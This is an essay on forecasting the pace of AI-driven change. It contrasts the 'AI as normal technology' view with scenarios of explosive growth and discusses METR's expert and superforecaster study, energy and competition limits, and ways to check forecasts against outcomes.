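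These problems don't affect forecasts of a particular event, such as a cure for a disease. The cure either exists or doesn't, and the time until it arrives is an ordinary number of years. Doubling also has a clear meaning for prices, deaths and kilowatt-hours. It therefore makes more sense to ask when AI will produce a cure that would take 50 years without it than to ask when it will produce 50 years' worth of medical progress.

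### Will AI spread like electricity?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. A normal technology in their sense can be important, but it changes society only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it, which has often taken decades.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, hold this view while expecting AI to keep improving quickly. They criticise AI executives who predict a century of progress within a few years, because such forecasts tend to ignore regulation, habit and politics. They are almost as critical of people who point to a bottleneck without asking how to ease it. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for example, they ask what prevents testing drugs by computer and how regulators could work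 differently. They also doubt that AI is as close to replacing researchers as its benchmark scores suggest. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

There is evidence that organisations change slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They also cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. However, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that people were taking up AI faster than they had taken up the personal computer. But reorganising a hospital around a chatbot takes much longer than the minute a person needs to start using one.

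Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* reaches a very different conclusion about the long run, though its author thinks forecasts of massive change in the next few years are unrealistic. Earlier machines could do only some jobs, so people moved into the others. AI may be the first technology to adapt to new work faster than people can. If capable robots follow, several historical patterns would end together. Labour would no longer grow slowly, skills would no longer take years to copy, and most output would no longer have to go towards meeting people's needs.

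The post illustrates this with an invented scenario. In 2055, ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres and begin building more, with no need for permits or retraining. Their number doubles every year for a decade and then every six months, reaching ten trillion by 2075. By then, ten trillion digital minds are also doing research, which would be roughly a million times the present human research effort.

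Earlier technologies such as electricity are a fair guide to the pace of future change if people still do the slow steps, such as learning new nursing procedures or reading applications. They are a poor guide if AI takes over the nursing and the reading, because electricity never ran the organisations that adopted it. Superintelligence could do the thinking in these jobs, but the law can reserve decisions for humans for as long as voters want.

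The two sides are also discussing different periods. Second Thoughts predicts AI of this kind within 50 years, and perhaps much sooner, so organisations could determine the pace for a decade or two before the comparison with electricity stops working. The comparison would probably hold longer in medicine than in manufacturing, because drug trials need patients, while a factory on Ceres can run without people.

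One reader of the post doubted that AI is becoming adaptable at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o had turned the reader's father's handwritten documents into gibberish, and no amount of instruction would have helped. Google's Gemini 3, a later model, could transcribe them. If AI learns new work mainly when companies release new models, it adapts at the speed of those releases, which may still be faster than people retrain.

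### What forecasters expected

In a pilot study (METR, August 2025), eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records on other subjects, estimated the chance that AI progress would suddenly accelerate. The study measured progress in effective compute, which is how much more computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match a new model. The forecasters estimated how likely effective compute was to grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to meet that threshold.

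| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | above 18% | below 0.5% |

The second row shows that the groups nearly agreed about what AI would have to do before they took a large acceleration seriously. A high score on day-long research tasks would not have persuaded them, since many expected AI to achieve that by 2027 anyway. Most experts thought an acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

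The extreme events included a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in one year and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for these events was enormous, and it persisted even when METR told them to assume a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally thought that such rapid progress would mean human-level AI, which would transform energy use. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent that. So the groups disagreed less about the speed of AI research than about whether the rest of the world would keep changing at its usual pace. The same question divides Kapoor and colleagues from Second Thoughts.

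The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also had to imagine a panel of experts to judge when two very different models were equally good, so its question only partly avoided the problem of having no scale.

The outcome is still open, because the last two-year period that would count begins in January 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, but this estimate covers one company and uses a different measure. Other forecasters have become bolder. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Bengio and colleagues were more cautious in February. They considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow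 down, continue or accelerate dramatically.

### Limits that do not depend on the past

Some predictions aren't extrapolated from past rates, so a change in the rates can't undermine them. One is that energy will limit growth. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much power from the Sun as people now use, which is about 13 doublings. If energy use kept pace with output, an economy that doubled every month would need all of that sunlight after 13 months. It could grow for longer by using energy more efficiently or by moving into space, but not at that speed for many years. Hanson's next mode would therefore have to be short. Even if output doubled only every two years, Hanson expects the economy to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades.

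Physical processes, such as the year of treatment in rentosertib's trial, will still have minimum durations with superintelligence. Past trials are therefore a fairly good guide to how long the disease takes, though a bad one for the time spent on recruitment and paperwork.

Competition is a less certain constraint, but it allows some predictions about a world with no precedent. In the 2008 essay, Hanson reasons that if a company can copy a skilled machine worker cheaply, wages for the same work will fall towards the cost of a copy. A country that banned such workers would give up so much wealth that a black market would follow, unless enforcement was worldwide and severe. Interest rates would rise to roughly the growth rate of the economy. Slow shipping would become very expensive, because the money tied up in cargo could otherwise have doubled in a month. These predictions don't require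 an estimate of λ or a list of past revolutions, but they assume many competing owners and would fail if one company or government controlled all the most capable AI.

### A sharp line or a gradual loss of accuracy?

Forecasts usually get worse gradually, with no particular doubling at which prediction stops working. If someone overestimates a growth rate by 20%, their forecast will be 15% too high after the quantity has doubled once, too high by a factor of four after ten doublings, and too high by a factor of 24 after 23. Faster progress means more doublings each year, so forecasts become unreliable sooner. If a forecast is useful for five years at today's pace, a similar one might be useful for only six months at ten times the pace.

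This gradual change can hide a sharp threshold. Second Thoughts gives the example of a virus. If each patient infects 0.9 others on average, the outbreak dies out, and if each infects 1.1, it spreads through the population. Starting from 100 patients, the next round has 90 cases or 110, a difference that chance could easily hide. After 100 rounds there are either no cases or more than a million. The returns to research effort have a similar threshold at 1. AI companies could cross it without anyone noticing, and researchers might confirm that they had only after several more doublings.

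The most direct way to notice that a historical comparison has stopped working is to check forecasts against outcomes. A forecaster's 80% intervals should miss about one outcome in five. If they start to miss half, and mostly on the same side, the relationships behind the forecasts have probably changed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that allows this kind of check, in which people predicted a year's results on AI benchmarks as well as effects such as revenue and public opinion.

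One set of recent forecasts already looks too slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), participants predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. By November, METR had measured time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete at a given success rate, of up to 27 hours for public models at the easier standard of 50% success. Even if their horizon at 80% were only a tenth as long, it would pass eight hours within six months at the current rate of doubling. This miss could be bad luck, though luck would be a less plausible explanation if forecasts repeatedly missed in the same direction.

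AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reports that world output has almost always doubled over some longer period before doubling in a quarter of that time, and the only apparent exceptions came before 3000 BC. If this pattern held, the economy would double in four years, growing about 19% a year, before it doubled in one. People would then have several years of obviously abnormal growth as a warning. They would have less time in Hanson's scenario, where output starts to double every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth.
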